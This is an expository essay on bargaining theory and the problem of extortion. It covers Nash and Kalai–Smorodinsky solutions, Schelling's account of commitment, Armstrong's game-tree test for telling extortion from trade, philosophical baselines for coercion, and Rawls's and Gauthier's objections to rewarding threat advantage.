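# Preventing extortion in bargaining: formal rules against threats between agents with different values

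## Bargaining, disagreement and commitment

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies parties who want different things but can all gain from an agreement. A buyer and a seller, or a union and an employer, usually have many possible agreements that both would prefer to no agreement, but they disagree about which to choose. One way to get a larger share is to make the alternative to agreement worse for the other side. A party makes a threat when it says it will do something another party dislikes unless that party meets a demand. In extortion, a party threatens to leave the other worse off than if it had made no demand, even though carrying out the threat would be bad for itself too, and does so only to win a concession. If extortion works, people have a reason to use it and to acquire the means to do so, and they sometimes carry out threats that fail. Theorists have therefore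 looked for bargaining rules under which a party can't get a better deal by being able to harm others.

Two people and three options are enough to raise the problem. Alice has only one action, which amounts to standing by, but she can pay Bob. Bob chooses among three options with these payoffs in dollars, where *h* is some positive number:

| Bob's choice | Alice gets | Bob gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
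| own favourite | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| joint best | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| harm | −*h* | 0 | −*h* |

### Outcomes and fallbacks

The payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent how much a party values an outcome. A party ranks gambles by their average utility. Utilities generally can't be compared between people, because doubling all of Alice's utilities, or adding ten to each, gives numbers that describe the same preferences. Here money serves as a common scale, assuming that an extra dollar is worth the same to Alice and Bob however many dollars they already have.

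*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), a study of cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, describes a bargaining game by its feasible set and its disagreement point. The feasible set contains every combination of payoffs that the parties can bring about together. The disagreement point consists of the payoffs they receive if they reach no agreement.

Side payments, which are transfers between the parties in a common currency, enlarge the feasible set. If Bob chooses joint best and Alice pays him *t*, she ends with 10 − *t* and he ends with 2 + *t*, so they can divide the 12 dollars however they like. Theorists call these transferable-utility games. Side payments also change which outcomes are Pareto-optimal. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no feasible change would make one party better off without making another worse off. Own favourite is Pareto-optimal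 without payments, because every other choice leaves Bob with less, but it stops being so when Alice can pay Bob 3 dollars to choose joint best, which leaves her with 7 instead of 0 and him with 5 instead of 4.

A party's maximin value is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Bob's is 4, since nobody can stop him from taking his own favourite. Alice's is −*h*, because she cannot prevent harm on her own.

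### Two formulas for dividing a gain

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should choose the feasible outcome that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. Write u₁ and u₂ for the payoffs of an agreement and d₁ and d₂ for those of disagreement. The Nash bargaining solution is then the agreement, at least as good as disagreement for both, that maximises

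(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Nash derived the formula from four conditions. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal, treat parties in symmetrical positions alike, and not depend on the scale on which any party reports utilities. Removing agreements that the parties would not have chosen anyway must also leave the outcome unchanged.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to the last condition in 1975. In their view a party's best possible agreement should count in its favour even if the parties do not choose it. Let a₁ and a₂ be the most that each party could get from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the Pareto-optimal outcome at which both parties obtain the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

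(u₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂).

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can differ. Suppose Carol and Dan cannot pay each other and must agree on one of two plans or on a lottery between them. The first plan gives Carol 5 and Dan 10, the second gives Carol 10 and Dan nothing, and without agreement both get nothing. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which is largest, at 50, if they adopt the first plan for certain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could have gained, which is 10 for both. They therefore adopt the first plan with probability two thirds, and each gets about 6.7 on average.

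The formulas give the same result for Alice and Bob, at least if each would choose their own favourite option without a deal. The disagreement point is then (0, 4), and agreement creates 8 dollars of new value, which each formula splits equally. Alice pays Bob 6 dollars and ends with 4, and Bob ends with 8.

That result depends heavily on the disagreement point, which both formulas take as given. Treutlein discusses two ways to set it. It could be a Nash equilibrium, where no party can gain by changing only its own plan. Without a deal, Alice and Bob would then each choose their own favourite. Or the parties could choose their disagreement actions to influence the bargain that follows, in which case they might choose harm instead. In a survey of bargaining models, Houba and Bolt treat bargaining without threats as the natural benchmark for bargaining with them. They count as a "threat" any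 action that negotiators can take outside the negotiating room.

### Why a threat may be empty

Harm gives Bob 0, when he could have had 4, so Alice may reasonably doubt that he would go through with it.

For example, let *h* be 5 and suppose that the law enforces contracts. Bob presents Alice with a contract under which she pays him 11 for joint best, and he announces that he will choose harm if she does not sign. Signing leaves Alice with −1 and Bob with 13. If Alice believes Bob, she signs, because −1 is better than −5. His announced plan and her signature even form a Nash equilibrium, because she cannot do better given his plan, and his threat never lowers his payoff, since she signs and he does not have to carry it out.

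Subgame perfection is a stricter requirement that excludes this equilibrium. Each party's plan must be its best course from every point that play could reach, including points that the parties expect never to reach. If Alice refuses, Bob then chooses among 4, 2 and 0, and he takes the 4. Alice can work this out beforehand, so she refuses despite the threat and ends with 0.

If Bob demanded 9 instead of 11, he would only be driving a hard bargain. Alice would gain from that contract even if she expected "own favourite" after a refusal, so Bob would not need to mention harm.

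### Binding oneself

Bob's threat would work if he could remove his own freedom to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling made this observation the centre of a theory of conflict. In Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, it takes the form of a paradox: the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. His example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher achieves little, since the seller knows it to be false. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The statement is now true, and the seller can take the offer or leave it. (The tactic has a weak spot. The seller may go to the third party and offer a modest sum to have the buyer released from the bet.)

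The essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), where Schelling defined a threat more narrowly than in everyday speech, as a person's assertion that he will do something he would plainly prefer not to do if the occasion arose. Someone who tells a trespasser that he will call the police, and who would want to call them anyway, is giving a warning rather than a threat. A commitment, which is a binding choice of future conduct made before the other side acts, makes a threat something the other side has to take seriously. This commitment is conditional, since it fixes how the threatener will respond to each thing the other side might do.

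Schelling also treated commitment as a matter of degree. He pictured it as a penalty that a person attaches to every course except the announced one. For example, Bob might deposit money with someone who keeps it if Alice refuses and Bob does not then choose harm. A deposit of 3 is too small, because choosing his own favourite would still leave Bob with 1, while harm would leave him with 0. A deposit of 5 makes the threat credible, because his own favourite would then leave him with −1.

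Real commitments are seldom this clean. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, sorts the methods of commitment into reducing one's freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. Negotiators stake their reputations, or send an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time. The other side can use the same methods. If Alice visibly commits first to paying no more than 3, Bob's threat cannot get him more than that. If each commits before learning of the other's commitment, Bob must carry out the harm and both lose. Schelling described the same danger for bargainers who send binding offers by letter, since each may already have signed when the other's letter arrives.

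Formulas like Nash's belong to cooperative game theory, which took binding agreements for granted. Myerson (2009) reports in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that Reinhard Selten remarked in 1964 that this approach had assumed away the problems of commitment. Selten and John Harsanyi, who did much to develop the analysis of games without binding agreements, later credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether players can make firm commitments.

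A threat need not hurt its victim more than its maker. Schelling rejected the opposite view, which he found in the work of R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. If *h* is only 1, harm leaves Bob 4 worse off and Alice 1 worse off than own favourite does. Yet if Bob has truly bound himself, Alice does better to pay him anything up to 11 than to refuse, because she compares only her own payoffs.

### Threats and promises

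Ordinary trade also needs commitment. If Alice pays Bob first, he can keep the money and still choose his own favourite option. If Bob first chooses the option that is jointly best, Alice can refuse to pay. Without an enforceable contract, subgame perfection rules out this mutually profitable trade along with the extortion, so banning all commitments would be a poor way to prevent extortion.

In Schelling's 1956 essay, a promise is a commitment to the other party, who may release the promiser from it, while a threat requires a commitment that the other party cannot dissolve. Schelling noted that corporations' legal "right" to be sued allows them to borrow and make contracts. A kidnapper may want to release his prisoner but find no way for the prisoner to make a believable promise of silence. Many threats also contain a promise, since Alice gains nothing by paying if Bob will choose harm anyway.

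Someone who makes a promise gives something up when it succeeds, because they then have to deliver, whereas someone who makes a threat loses something when it fails. So people have a reason to keep promises small. If Alice offers 6 when 3 would have been enough, she loses the difference. If Bob threatens a loss of 50 when 5 would have been enough, and Alice complies, he loses nothing by the excess. Apart from the resources needed to be able to do harm, the main limit on the size of a threat is the chance that somebody will have to carry it out.

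Schelling worked out how strong that restraint is. Suppose compliance is worth 1 to the threatener and 0 to the victim, while defiance that goes unpunished is worth 0 to the threatener and 1 to the victim. Punishment leaves the threatener with −Y and the victim with −X. The threatener commits himself to punish defiance with probability π instead of for certain. Defiance then brings the victim (1 − π) − πX on average, which is less than 0 only if

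π > 1 / (1 + X).

Let P be the probability that the threat fails for reasons unrelated to its size, such as a garbled message or a victim with unusual preferences. The threatener's average payoff is (1 − P) − PπY, so the best policy is the smallest π that still deters. If X is 4, Y is 20 and P is 0.1, a threat of certain punishment yields −1.1 on average, which is worse than making no threat. A threat to punish with a probability just over 0.2 yields about 0.5. Moderate threats therefore do better, but a careful threatener can still find it worthwhile to make threats that it will have to carry out from time to time.

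Subgame perfection therefore protects Alice only as long as Bob cannot bind himself. Once he can, a rule for dividing the gains has to specify how much, if anything, his power to harm her should add to his share. Suppose Bob cannot harm Alice. She could offer him just over 2 dollars for joint best, making it slightly better for him than own favourite, and keep nearly 8 for herself. Or Bob could hold out for nearly the whole 12, since Alice would otherwise get nothing. Splitting the difference gives him 8 in total. If Bob can instead commit to harming Alice unless she pays, she would pay almost 10 + *h* to avoid it. Bob could then end with almost 12 + *h*, although he never does any harm and nobody wants him to. The rule also has to specify whether Bob should receive more if he raises *h* from 5 to 50 the day before the talks.

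## Telling extortion from trade

A rule against extortion must allow ordinary trade, so it needs a definition that separates the two. A threat alone does not make an exchange extortion, because everyone who haggles makes threats. A seller who names a price implies that he will keep his goods if the buyer does not pay it. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed distinguishing extortion from trade by comparing the outcomes of a short game.

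### Armstrong's game tree

The game has at most three moves. The extorter either leaves the victim alone or makes a demand backed by a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists. If she resists, the extorter either carries out the threat or backs down. Armstrong calls the outcome in which the extorter leaves the victim alone the "default", and it is the baseline for measuring harm.

Suppose a racketeer tells a shopkeeper to pay him $500 or he will burn down her storeroom. Payoffs are in hundreds of dollars, with the racketeer's first. The baseline is (0, 0), surrender is (5, −5), and execution is (−1, −20), since arson takes effort and carries risk for him. Backing down is also (0, 0) if it doesn't hurt his reputation.

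Armstrong first requires that the victim's surrender be the extorter's best outcome. This excludes an arsonist who would rather have the fire than the money. The victim must also prefer the baseline to surrender. This excludes most sales, because a customer who buys something she wants is better off than if nobody had offered it.

Two further conditions concern how carrying out the threat would affect the person who makes it. First, he must prefer backing down to carrying it out. A bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage fails this condition, because it does better by taking the house than by forgetting the debt. Second, he must prefer the baseline to carrying out the threat, which excludes harm he would have done for his own benefit anyway. A competitor who opens a shop next door may cost the shopkeeper as much as a fire would, but if he expects to profit,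 he has reason to open it whether or not she might pay him to stay away.

Finally, the victim must prefer the baseline to execution. Armstrong treats this as the mark that separates extortion from other threats, because the victim ends up worse off by resisting than if the extorter had never approached her. It excludes threats that would only return her to where she started. (For threats that could succeed, the condition is nearly redundant. A sensible victim surrenders only if execution would be worse for her than surrender, and surrender is already worse than the baseline.)

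Threatening to walk away from a sale is not extortion under this test. Suppose a bicycle is worth 60 dollars to its owner and 100 to a buyer, and the owner says he will leave unless she pays 90. If she pays, he gains 30 and she gains 10. If he leaves, neither gains anything, just as if they had never met. If he backs down and takes 75, he gains 15 and she gains 25. The table applies the conditions to the racketeer and the bicycle sale, and its last column uses a different baseline.

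| Condition | Racketeer | Bicycle, baseline no sale | Bicycle, baseline sale at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatener's best outcome is surrender | yes | yes | yes |
| Victim prefers baseline to surrender | yes (0 > −5) | no (0 < 10) | yes (25 > 10) |
| Threatener prefers backing down to execution | yes (0 > −1) | yes (15 > 0) | yes (15 > 0) |
| Threatener prefers baseline to execution | yes (0 > −1) | no (0 = 0) | yes (15 > 0) |
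| Victim prefers baseline to execution | yes (0 > −20) | no (0 = 0) | yes (25 > 0) |

None of the conditions involves fairness, so calling a threat extortion doesn't settle whether it is justified. Armstrong points out that people can extort fair treatment, and that many boycotts by the American civil rights movement would count as extortion under some choices of baseline. The tree covers only threats of harm, but people can also extract money by promising rewards that would upset a game.

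### The choice of baseline

The last column of the table might describe a seller who had agreed to 75 and raises the price to 90 when the buyer arrives with the money. If the sale at 75 is the baseline, the seller's threat to walk away meets every condition for extortion, even though the payoffs from paying, walking away and backing down are the same as before.

Armstrong thinks disagreement over the baseline is a key reason extortion is hard to identify in real life. In one of his examples, a firm wants to cut wages from 20 dollars an hour to 18, and a stoppage would hurt both sides. The union can argue that the baseline is 20 because the firm has a long-standing policy of decent pay. On that view, management is extorting the workers if it threatens to lock them out unless they accept the cut. Management can reply that falling pay is the baseline, because the firm is supposed to make a profit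 and its industry is declining. The union is then the extorter if it threatens to strike for 20. If the two sides roughly agree on 19, either may claim that as the baseline for the next round.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 has the same structure with higher stakes. The Americans thought the baseline was clearly no nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union thought it was just as clear that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. The American blockade was a threat of harm meant to force a concession if judged from the Soviet baseline, but a response to a Soviet breach if judged from the American one. Armstrong adds that once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the baseline seemed to be nuclear war. Practically no threat from either side could have left the other worse off than that.

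Negotiators know that the baseline matters, so they argue over it. One negotiator may say that he is happy with the terms himself but is not sure he can control his army when it arrives. He presents the harm as something that will happen anyway and his price as payment for helping to prevent it. Similarly, a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them to the couple for a large sum is plainly a blackmailer. But if the couple happened to be in the background of a picture of someone else, he can say he is suppressing it as a favour for a reasonable fee.

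### Predicted and moral baselines

Philosophers ran into this problem when they tried to define coercion. Most of the modern debate goes back to Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969), which focuses on coercion by threat. Threats and offers can have the same form, in which one person will bring about some consequence if and only if the other does a certain thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Coercion* compares a robber, who will harm a passer-by if she keeps her valuables, with a salesman, who will provide no holiday if the customer keeps her money. To tell them apart, one compares the consequence the recipient likes less with a baseline, which in these cases is what normally happens. The robber is making a threat because people who keep their valuables do not normally come to harm, whereas the salesman is making an offer because people normally go without a free holiday.

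Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but "expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. In his best-known example, a slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to spare him the next beating if he does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what the slave would predict, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Nozick resolved this by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. Since the slave would rather not be beaten at all, the owner is threatening him.

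Michael Gorr replied that if the recipient's preferences matter when the two baselines differ, it is unclear why they should matter less when the baselines agree. But people can prefer almost anything, including free electricity, and measured from that baseline a power company threatens its customers when it says it will cut off those who do not pay. Gorr accepted some odd results of this sort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he would say that Smith coerces Jones if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith offers to change his habits for a fee.

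Judging a proposal only by what people expected to happen works no better. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) describes a shop that has sold bread for 10 lira for a year and then raises the price sharply. Customers who refuse to pay more will get no bread, which is worse than they expected, yet the shop has surely made them a worse offer, not a threat. The test gives an even stranger result in a case the handout takes from Nozick, in which a passer-by names a price for saving a drowning man. The proposal counts as a threat if people there routinely rescue strangers, but as an offer if they usually let them drown.

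Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) is the most prominent defence of a moral baseline. In his view, a proposal is a threat if the proposer indicates that he will leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be if she refuses, often by violating her rights. The threat coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* explains this second requirement as meaning that she is morally entitled to give in. For example, someone may be entitled to damage a car to save her own arm, but not to kill a person to save her flowers.

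Wertheimer's approach works well for the cases of the slave and the bread. It is less useful for bargainers with different values, because they may disagree about who is entitled to what, and a party accused of extortion will often say it is only claiming its due. Wertheimer accepted several baselines and thought the right one depends on what is at issue in the claim.

Blackmail causes a further difficulty because someone who threatens to report a crime has every right to report it. Kiener notes that some moral theorists therefore also count a proposal as illegitimate when the threatened act is rightful but has no proper connection with the demand, as when a person threatens to report someone to the police unless she enrols in a clinical trial. Critics of moral baselines object that a police officer who orders an armed man to drop his gun or be shot coerces him just as a robber would, although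 the officer acts within his rights.

David Zimmerman, one of these critics, defended a morally neutral baseline in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981). He also thought that an offer can coerce if the person making it has kept the recipient from being in a better position, as when an employer offers someone a badly paid job while preventing her from looking for work elsewhere. His point also applies to Armstrong's conditions. If the racketeer secretly burns the storeroom and then sells the shopkeeper overpriced building materials, the sale counts as trade when measured from the moment before his offer, because she prefers buying the materials to being left with the ruin.

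### Rival definitions

Another possible definition of extortion is an offer that the victim wishes the other party had never been able to make. Suppose a man plays loud music and will turn it down for 10 dollars. Whatever his reason for playing it, his neighbour can either put up with the noise or pay him to turn it down. If he plays it because he loves it, she is glad that she can pay him, since otherwise the noise would go on. If he plays it only to collect the money, she would be better off if payment were impossible, because he would then have no reason to make the noise.

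The definition gives the right answer here but the wrong one in the following case. Suppose one of two flatmates has always done all the chores, then says she will stop unless the other does half. He wishes she had never been able to make this offer, since he was getting a clean flat without doing any work. The definition therefore counts her offer as extortion, though few people would.

In a variant, a demand counts as extortion if its target would gain from a reputation for refusing. This separates ransoms from suppliers' bills, since people are worse off if they are known to pay kidnappers but better off if they are known to pay their suppliers. But it also makes the seller's demand of 90 for the bicycle extortion, although the buyer is better off paying it than going without. If the seller knew that she never paid more than 65, he would take 65, and she would gain 35 instead of 10. A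 police officer who threatens to shoot a kidnapper unless he releases his hostage would also be committing extortion, since the kidnapper would have done better with a reputation for never giving in.

Under a more promising definition, extortion is a threat to do something harmful that the threatener would choose only because he expects the victim to respond. This covers the racketeer and the man who makes noise for money, and it leaves out the music lover. But it also covers people who use the same means to resist a bad deal. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 10 dollars, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the second player announces that she will reject anything below 5 dollars. Rejecting an offer of 4 dollars would cost her that amount, and she plans to do it only because the announcement may bring a better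 proposal. By this definition she is an extortionist, even though she asks for no more than half.

The definition also misses some cases that look like extortion. Armstrong imagines photographers who take pictures for innocent reasons, but who can make a living only if they happen to work where lovers meet. Those who work elsewhere change jobs, and couples pay the ones who remain as they would pay a blackmailer. A gang could get a similar result on purpose by hiring a man who enjoys setting fires. He would burn the storeroom whatever the shopkeeper did, so recognizing the extortion would require asking why the gang chose him.

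### What an arbitrator would have to observe

Suppose an arbitrator wants to disregard extortion when she divides the gains from an agreement. Each of Armstrong's conditions compares two outcomes for the same party, so she needs only each side's ranking of the outcomes and does not have to compare utilities between people. But she cannot observe the baseline, because it is what would have happened if nobody had made a demand. She also has to find out whether carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off, and he has a reason to mislead her. If she disregards only threats that would harm the threatener, a racketeer who threatens arson will claim that he would profit from the fire.

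Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings depends on motives, which are harder still to observe. The handout on Nozick describes an employer who announces that he will close his business if the workers vote for a union. The same announcement is a threat if he would rather stay open, and a warning if he would rather close and makes it only to inform the workers. Opinions differ about an employer who would rather close but makes the announcement to influence the vote. The handout also counts it as a threat if he is indifferent between closing and staying open and makes it to deter the workers, whereas Armstrong's conditions exclude that case because closing would not leave him worse off.

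To apply a moral baseline, the arbitrator would need an account of each side's rights that both sides accept, which she can't get by observing their conduct. To apply the definitions that depend on payment or on the expected response, she would need to know what the threatener would have done if he had been sure that nobody would pay. His past behaviour may help her judge this. For example, if a man played the same loud music while the flat next door was empty, he was probably not doing it for the money.

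The means of harm can also be evidence of extortion. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of how threats work, gives an example in which two people own $10,000 each and one has a button that would destroy all the other's money at a cost of $500 to herself. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. She has no use for the button except to back up a demand, so an arbitrator who knew the payoffs could be fairly confident that this was extortion. An army or a public prosecutor's office has other uses, so whoever controls it can always say that they were going to use it anyway.

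## Whether bargainers should be allowed to threaten

An arbitrator who could recognise every case of extortion would still have to decide whether threats should influence the settlement. She might allow it, since the parties will have threats in mind whatever she does. Or she might try to prevent it, and risk depriving people of threats that do some good.

### The cost of threats

The simplest objection to threats is that people sometimes carry them out. If Bob harms Alice, their combined payoff is −*h* dollars instead of 12. A threat that always worked would avoid this loss, but Bob would usually still have to spend resources to be able to make it.

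In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) compared how heavily people arm themselves under different bargaining rules. In their model, two parties claim the same land. Each divides its labour between farming and making guns, which raise its chance of winning a fight. They then divide the land peacefully by a rule both knew in advance. One rule gives both the same gain over what they would expect from fighting. Another, called equal sacrifice, makes both give up the same amount from the best deal each could have hoped for. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lies between the two.

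If the parties are identical, each gets half the land under any of these rules. But they make the most guns under the equal-gains rule, fewer under Kalai–Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Labour spent on guns is lost to farming, so their payoffs are lowest under equal gains and highest under equal sacrifice. Under equal gains, a party that makes another gun keeps the whole benefit of its stronger claim, while its rival bears part of the loss because there is less to share. Under equal sacrifice, another gun helps its owner only by lowering the best deal the rival could hope for, and it lowers the owner's best deal too.

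The ranking can fail when the parties are very unequal, and they have some reason to arm even under equal sacrifice. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, added the possibility of trade after a peaceful settlement. When the gains from trade are large, at least one of the equal-gains and equal-sacrifice rules can keep the peace without any arming, but the Nash solution always leads to some. When the gains are small, the parties arm under all three rules and do best under equal sacrifice.

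### Braithwaite's musicians

If one party enjoys what another hates, it can harm the other with little sacrifice and without building anything, and parties with opposed values are often in this position. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite happened to choose such a case when he tried to show that game theory could settle a moral dispute, in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955). Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, live next door to each other and have to divide up the evenings on which they play. Each would most like to play alone. Luke prefers silence to both playing at once, and Matthew prefers both playing to silence.

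The following invented numbers show how the method works. They give the value of an evening to each man in a common unit.

| Who plays | Luke | Matthew | Matthew's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew alone | 3 | 13 | 10 |
| Luke alone | 13 | 3 | −10 |
| both | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| neither | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Braithwaite built on a scheme by the game theorist Howard Raiffa. The arbitrator first imagines a contest in which Matthew tries to maximize his lead and Luke tries to minimize it. Whatever the other does, each does better in this contest by playing, so both play and Matthew leads by 2. The arbitrator then looks for the best arrangement that preserves this lead. Matthew should play alone on six evenings out of ten and Luke on the other four, which gives Matthew an average of 9 and Luke an average of 7.

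Neither man would choose the din for its own sake, because each would rather listen to his neighbour, which is worth 3 to him, than join in. The din matters only because it hurts Luke more than Matthew. If the arbitrator started from silence and gave both men equal gains, Luke would play on six evenings and Matthew on four.

Braithwaite's method gave Matthew 26 evenings to Luke's 17. In *Justice as Fairness*, John Rawls (1958) objected that Matthew owed the extra evenings to a "threat advantage" that came purely from his taste for noise, and that dividing things according to people's threats is hardly fair. In his variant of the example, Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke is playing too, while Luke plays violin sonatas. Luke then has nothing to threaten Matthew with, and the method lets Matthew play as often as he likes.

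Rawls thought that nobody could analyse fairness by starting from a particular dispute and taking the parties' preferences and positions as given. He imagined people agreeing on principles for judging complaints before they know which complaints will arise, and being bound by them afterwards. For example, a trumpeter who proposed division according to threat advantage would have to accept the same principle when a drummer moved in upstairs. Rawls did not change his mind. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a 2001 passage in which he denied that threat advantage, political power, wealth or native endowments could be the basis of political justice.

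The objection covers more than extortion. The drummer plays because he enjoys it and would play even if Luke had nothing to offer him, so a rule against extortion would not help the violinist, who needs a right to some quiet. The objection also concerns only fairness. Rawls accepted that game theory might describe how rational people without morals behave, and he gave a purely selfish trumpeter no reason to surrender his advantage.

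### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier (1986) tried to supply such a reason in *Morals by agreement*. He wanted to derive moral constraints from what rational people would accept for their own benefit, so he had to decide where their bargaining should start. He rejected John Harsanyi's proposal to start from the threat point, at which the parties do whatever would most improve their bargaining positions. He also rejected James Buchanan's proposal to start from what would happen if nobody cooperated, since that could include what some people had plundered from others.

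Gauthier's starting point excludes any advantage that people gain by making others worse off. He called this condition the proviso, after John Locke's requirement that people who take land leave "enough, and as good" for others. In *Right Constraints?*, Lehning (1990) writes that it forbids people to worsen the situation of others "except where this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own position". It does not require them to improve anyone's situation. For example, Bob may choose his favourite option, which leaves Alice without a benefit, but he may not choose harm, which would leave them both worse off. Bargaining therefore starts from (0, 4), however large *h* is.

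The drummer would be worse off if he stopped playing, so the exception for avoiding one's own loss seems to let him continue, and the violinist does no better than under Braithwaite's scheme.

Gauthier argued that rational people would accept the proviso because cooperation without it tends to be unstable. Such cooperation would depend on ideology, entrenched historical advantages or one side's better technology. If a country wins terms with superior weapons, for instance, its neighbour can challenge them as soon as it catches up. But this argument may not persuade a threatener who expects to stay ahead or who cares only about the present deal.

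Gauthier also relied on a disposition he called "narrow compliance", roughly a readiness to cooperate only on fair terms. If enough people have it, extortionists lose the benefits of cooperation. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a problem in his account of this disposition, and *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons, 1994) offered an amended definition to resolve it. But threateners can adopt dispositions too. If Alice commits to refusing any deal that rewards threats, Bob can commit to refusing any deal that doesn't, and self-interest alone doesn't settle which of them should give way. If they had to choose a rule before learning who would have the power to harm, they would have good reason to exclude threats, which add nothing to the total benefit and sometimes destroy part of it. Once Bob knows he has the power, that argument no longer appeals to his interests.

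### Deterrence and enforcement

A complete ban on threats would also remove some that benefit everyone. *Game Theory and Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) describes Edna Ullmann-Margalit's example of two soldiers who must each decide whether to stay at their mortars or flee. If both stay, each gets a payoff of 2, and if both flee, each gets 1. If only one flees, he gets 3 and his comrade gets 0. Each does better by fleeing whatever the other does, so both flee, although both would prefer that both stayed. A promise to stay doesn't help if each expects the other to break it.

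Now suppose the soldiers can arrange for anyone who flees to suffer a penalty of *s*. Fleeing then brings 3 − *s* if the other man stays and 1 − *s* if he flees, compared with 2 and 0 for staying. If *s* is more than 1, both stay, and neither suffers the penalty. The threat raises their joint payoff from 2 to 4. Research on repeated dealings also suggests that threats can help people cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Robert Axelrod, and later Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, found that cooperation needs at least some people who will punish those who exploit others.

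Supporters of a ban can reply that punishing a breach differs from demanding a concession. A soldier can avoid the penalty by doing what he agreed to do, and he would accept the penalty in advance because it leaves him with 2 instead of 1. The shopkeeper can avoid the fire only by giving up 500 dollars she did not owe, and she would be better off if the racketeer could not start one. A rule could therefore allow penalties that the parties accepted beforehand and still give bargainers nothing for threats made to get better terms.

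Deterrence often involves no agreement, but a similar distinction applies. When a country threatens to retaliate if its neighbour invades, the neighbour can comply just by not invading. That leaves it at the baseline, so Armstrong's conditions do not classify the threat as extortion. This reasoning works only if the two countries agree on the baseline.

An extortionist can disguise a demand as an agreement. A racketeer might force a shopkeeper to sign a contract for "protection", then burn her shop and call it a penalty for breach. To rule this out, an arbitrator would have to ask how he got her signature as well as whether she broke the terms. Punishment can also uphold bad terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who are willing to police norms can make almost any norm stable, and that policing often burdens those who do it.

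### The weak and the powerful

Workers who strike and customers who boycott may have little to bargain with except the trouble they can cause, so a ban on threats could leave them at the mercy of people who don't need to threaten anyone. Gauthier's distinction between worsening someone's situation and failing to improve it partly answers this worry. Strikers withhold their labour and boycotters withhold their custom, which ordinarily leaves the employer or shop no worse off than if it had never dealt with them. The distinction gives less protection to workers who wait until the harvest is ripe before they strike, or to pickets who turn other people's customers away.

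Permission to threaten also applies to both sides. If strikers may cause losses to get better terms, employers can claim the same right when they lock workers out or blacklist them. Whether this helps the weaker party depends on which side can do more damage while suffering less itself. Sometimes that is the workers, but people with money, weapons or time to wait often have the advantage in threats as well.

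The powerful may reject a rule that ignores their power. In *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, Esteban and Sákovics (2008) defend a version of this view, which they trace to Thomas Hobbes. They argue that an agreement everyone accepts will at least partly reflect what each could get by fighting. In their example, two siblings inherit 10 euros. If they fight over it, they waste 7, and the stronger gets 2 and the weaker 1. Since neither will accept less than that, they can agree on those amounts and dispute only the remaining 7 euros. A fight over the 7 would again bring them 2 and 1 and waste the other 4, so they can settle those amounts too. Repeating this divides the whole inheritance two to one, which gives the stronger sibling about 6.67 euros. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would give that sibling 5.5.

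The risk of rejection does not by itself justify paying him that much. He can expect 2 euros from a fight, so he has reason to accept any settlement that gives him more, including an equal split. Esteban and Sákovics predict that power will also determine how the siblings divide the rest, but they leave aside whether the result is just. Their argument is compatible with a rule against rewarding threats if the rule gives everyone at least what they could secure without an agreement.

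It may still be hard to persuade powerful parties to adopt such a rule. Rawls assumed that his parties were equal enough in power that none could normally dominate the others. Anbarci and colleagues likewise considered identical parties when they proved that both sides gain from a rule less sensitive to guns. When one side is much stronger, it may do better under a rule that rewards its strength, even after paying for the guns.

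### Forbidding threats, refusing to reward them and limiting the harm

People who argue about whether to "allow" threats may have different policies in mind. A town troubled by racketeers could make it a crime to demand protection money. It would then need a definition of extortion that courts can apply, evidence of what the racketeer said or meant, and police strong enough to punish him. The ban would depend on a threat of punishment. Countries usually have no common authority that could enforce such a ban, and they can convey threats without saying anything. Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces the threat or use of force and says the country will never maintain armed forces, yet Anbarci and colleagues point out that Japan later introduced "self-defense" forces. They observe more generally that there seems to be a norm against explicit threats, but "everybody arms". In their model,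 such a norm does some good if it makes settlements depend less on arms.

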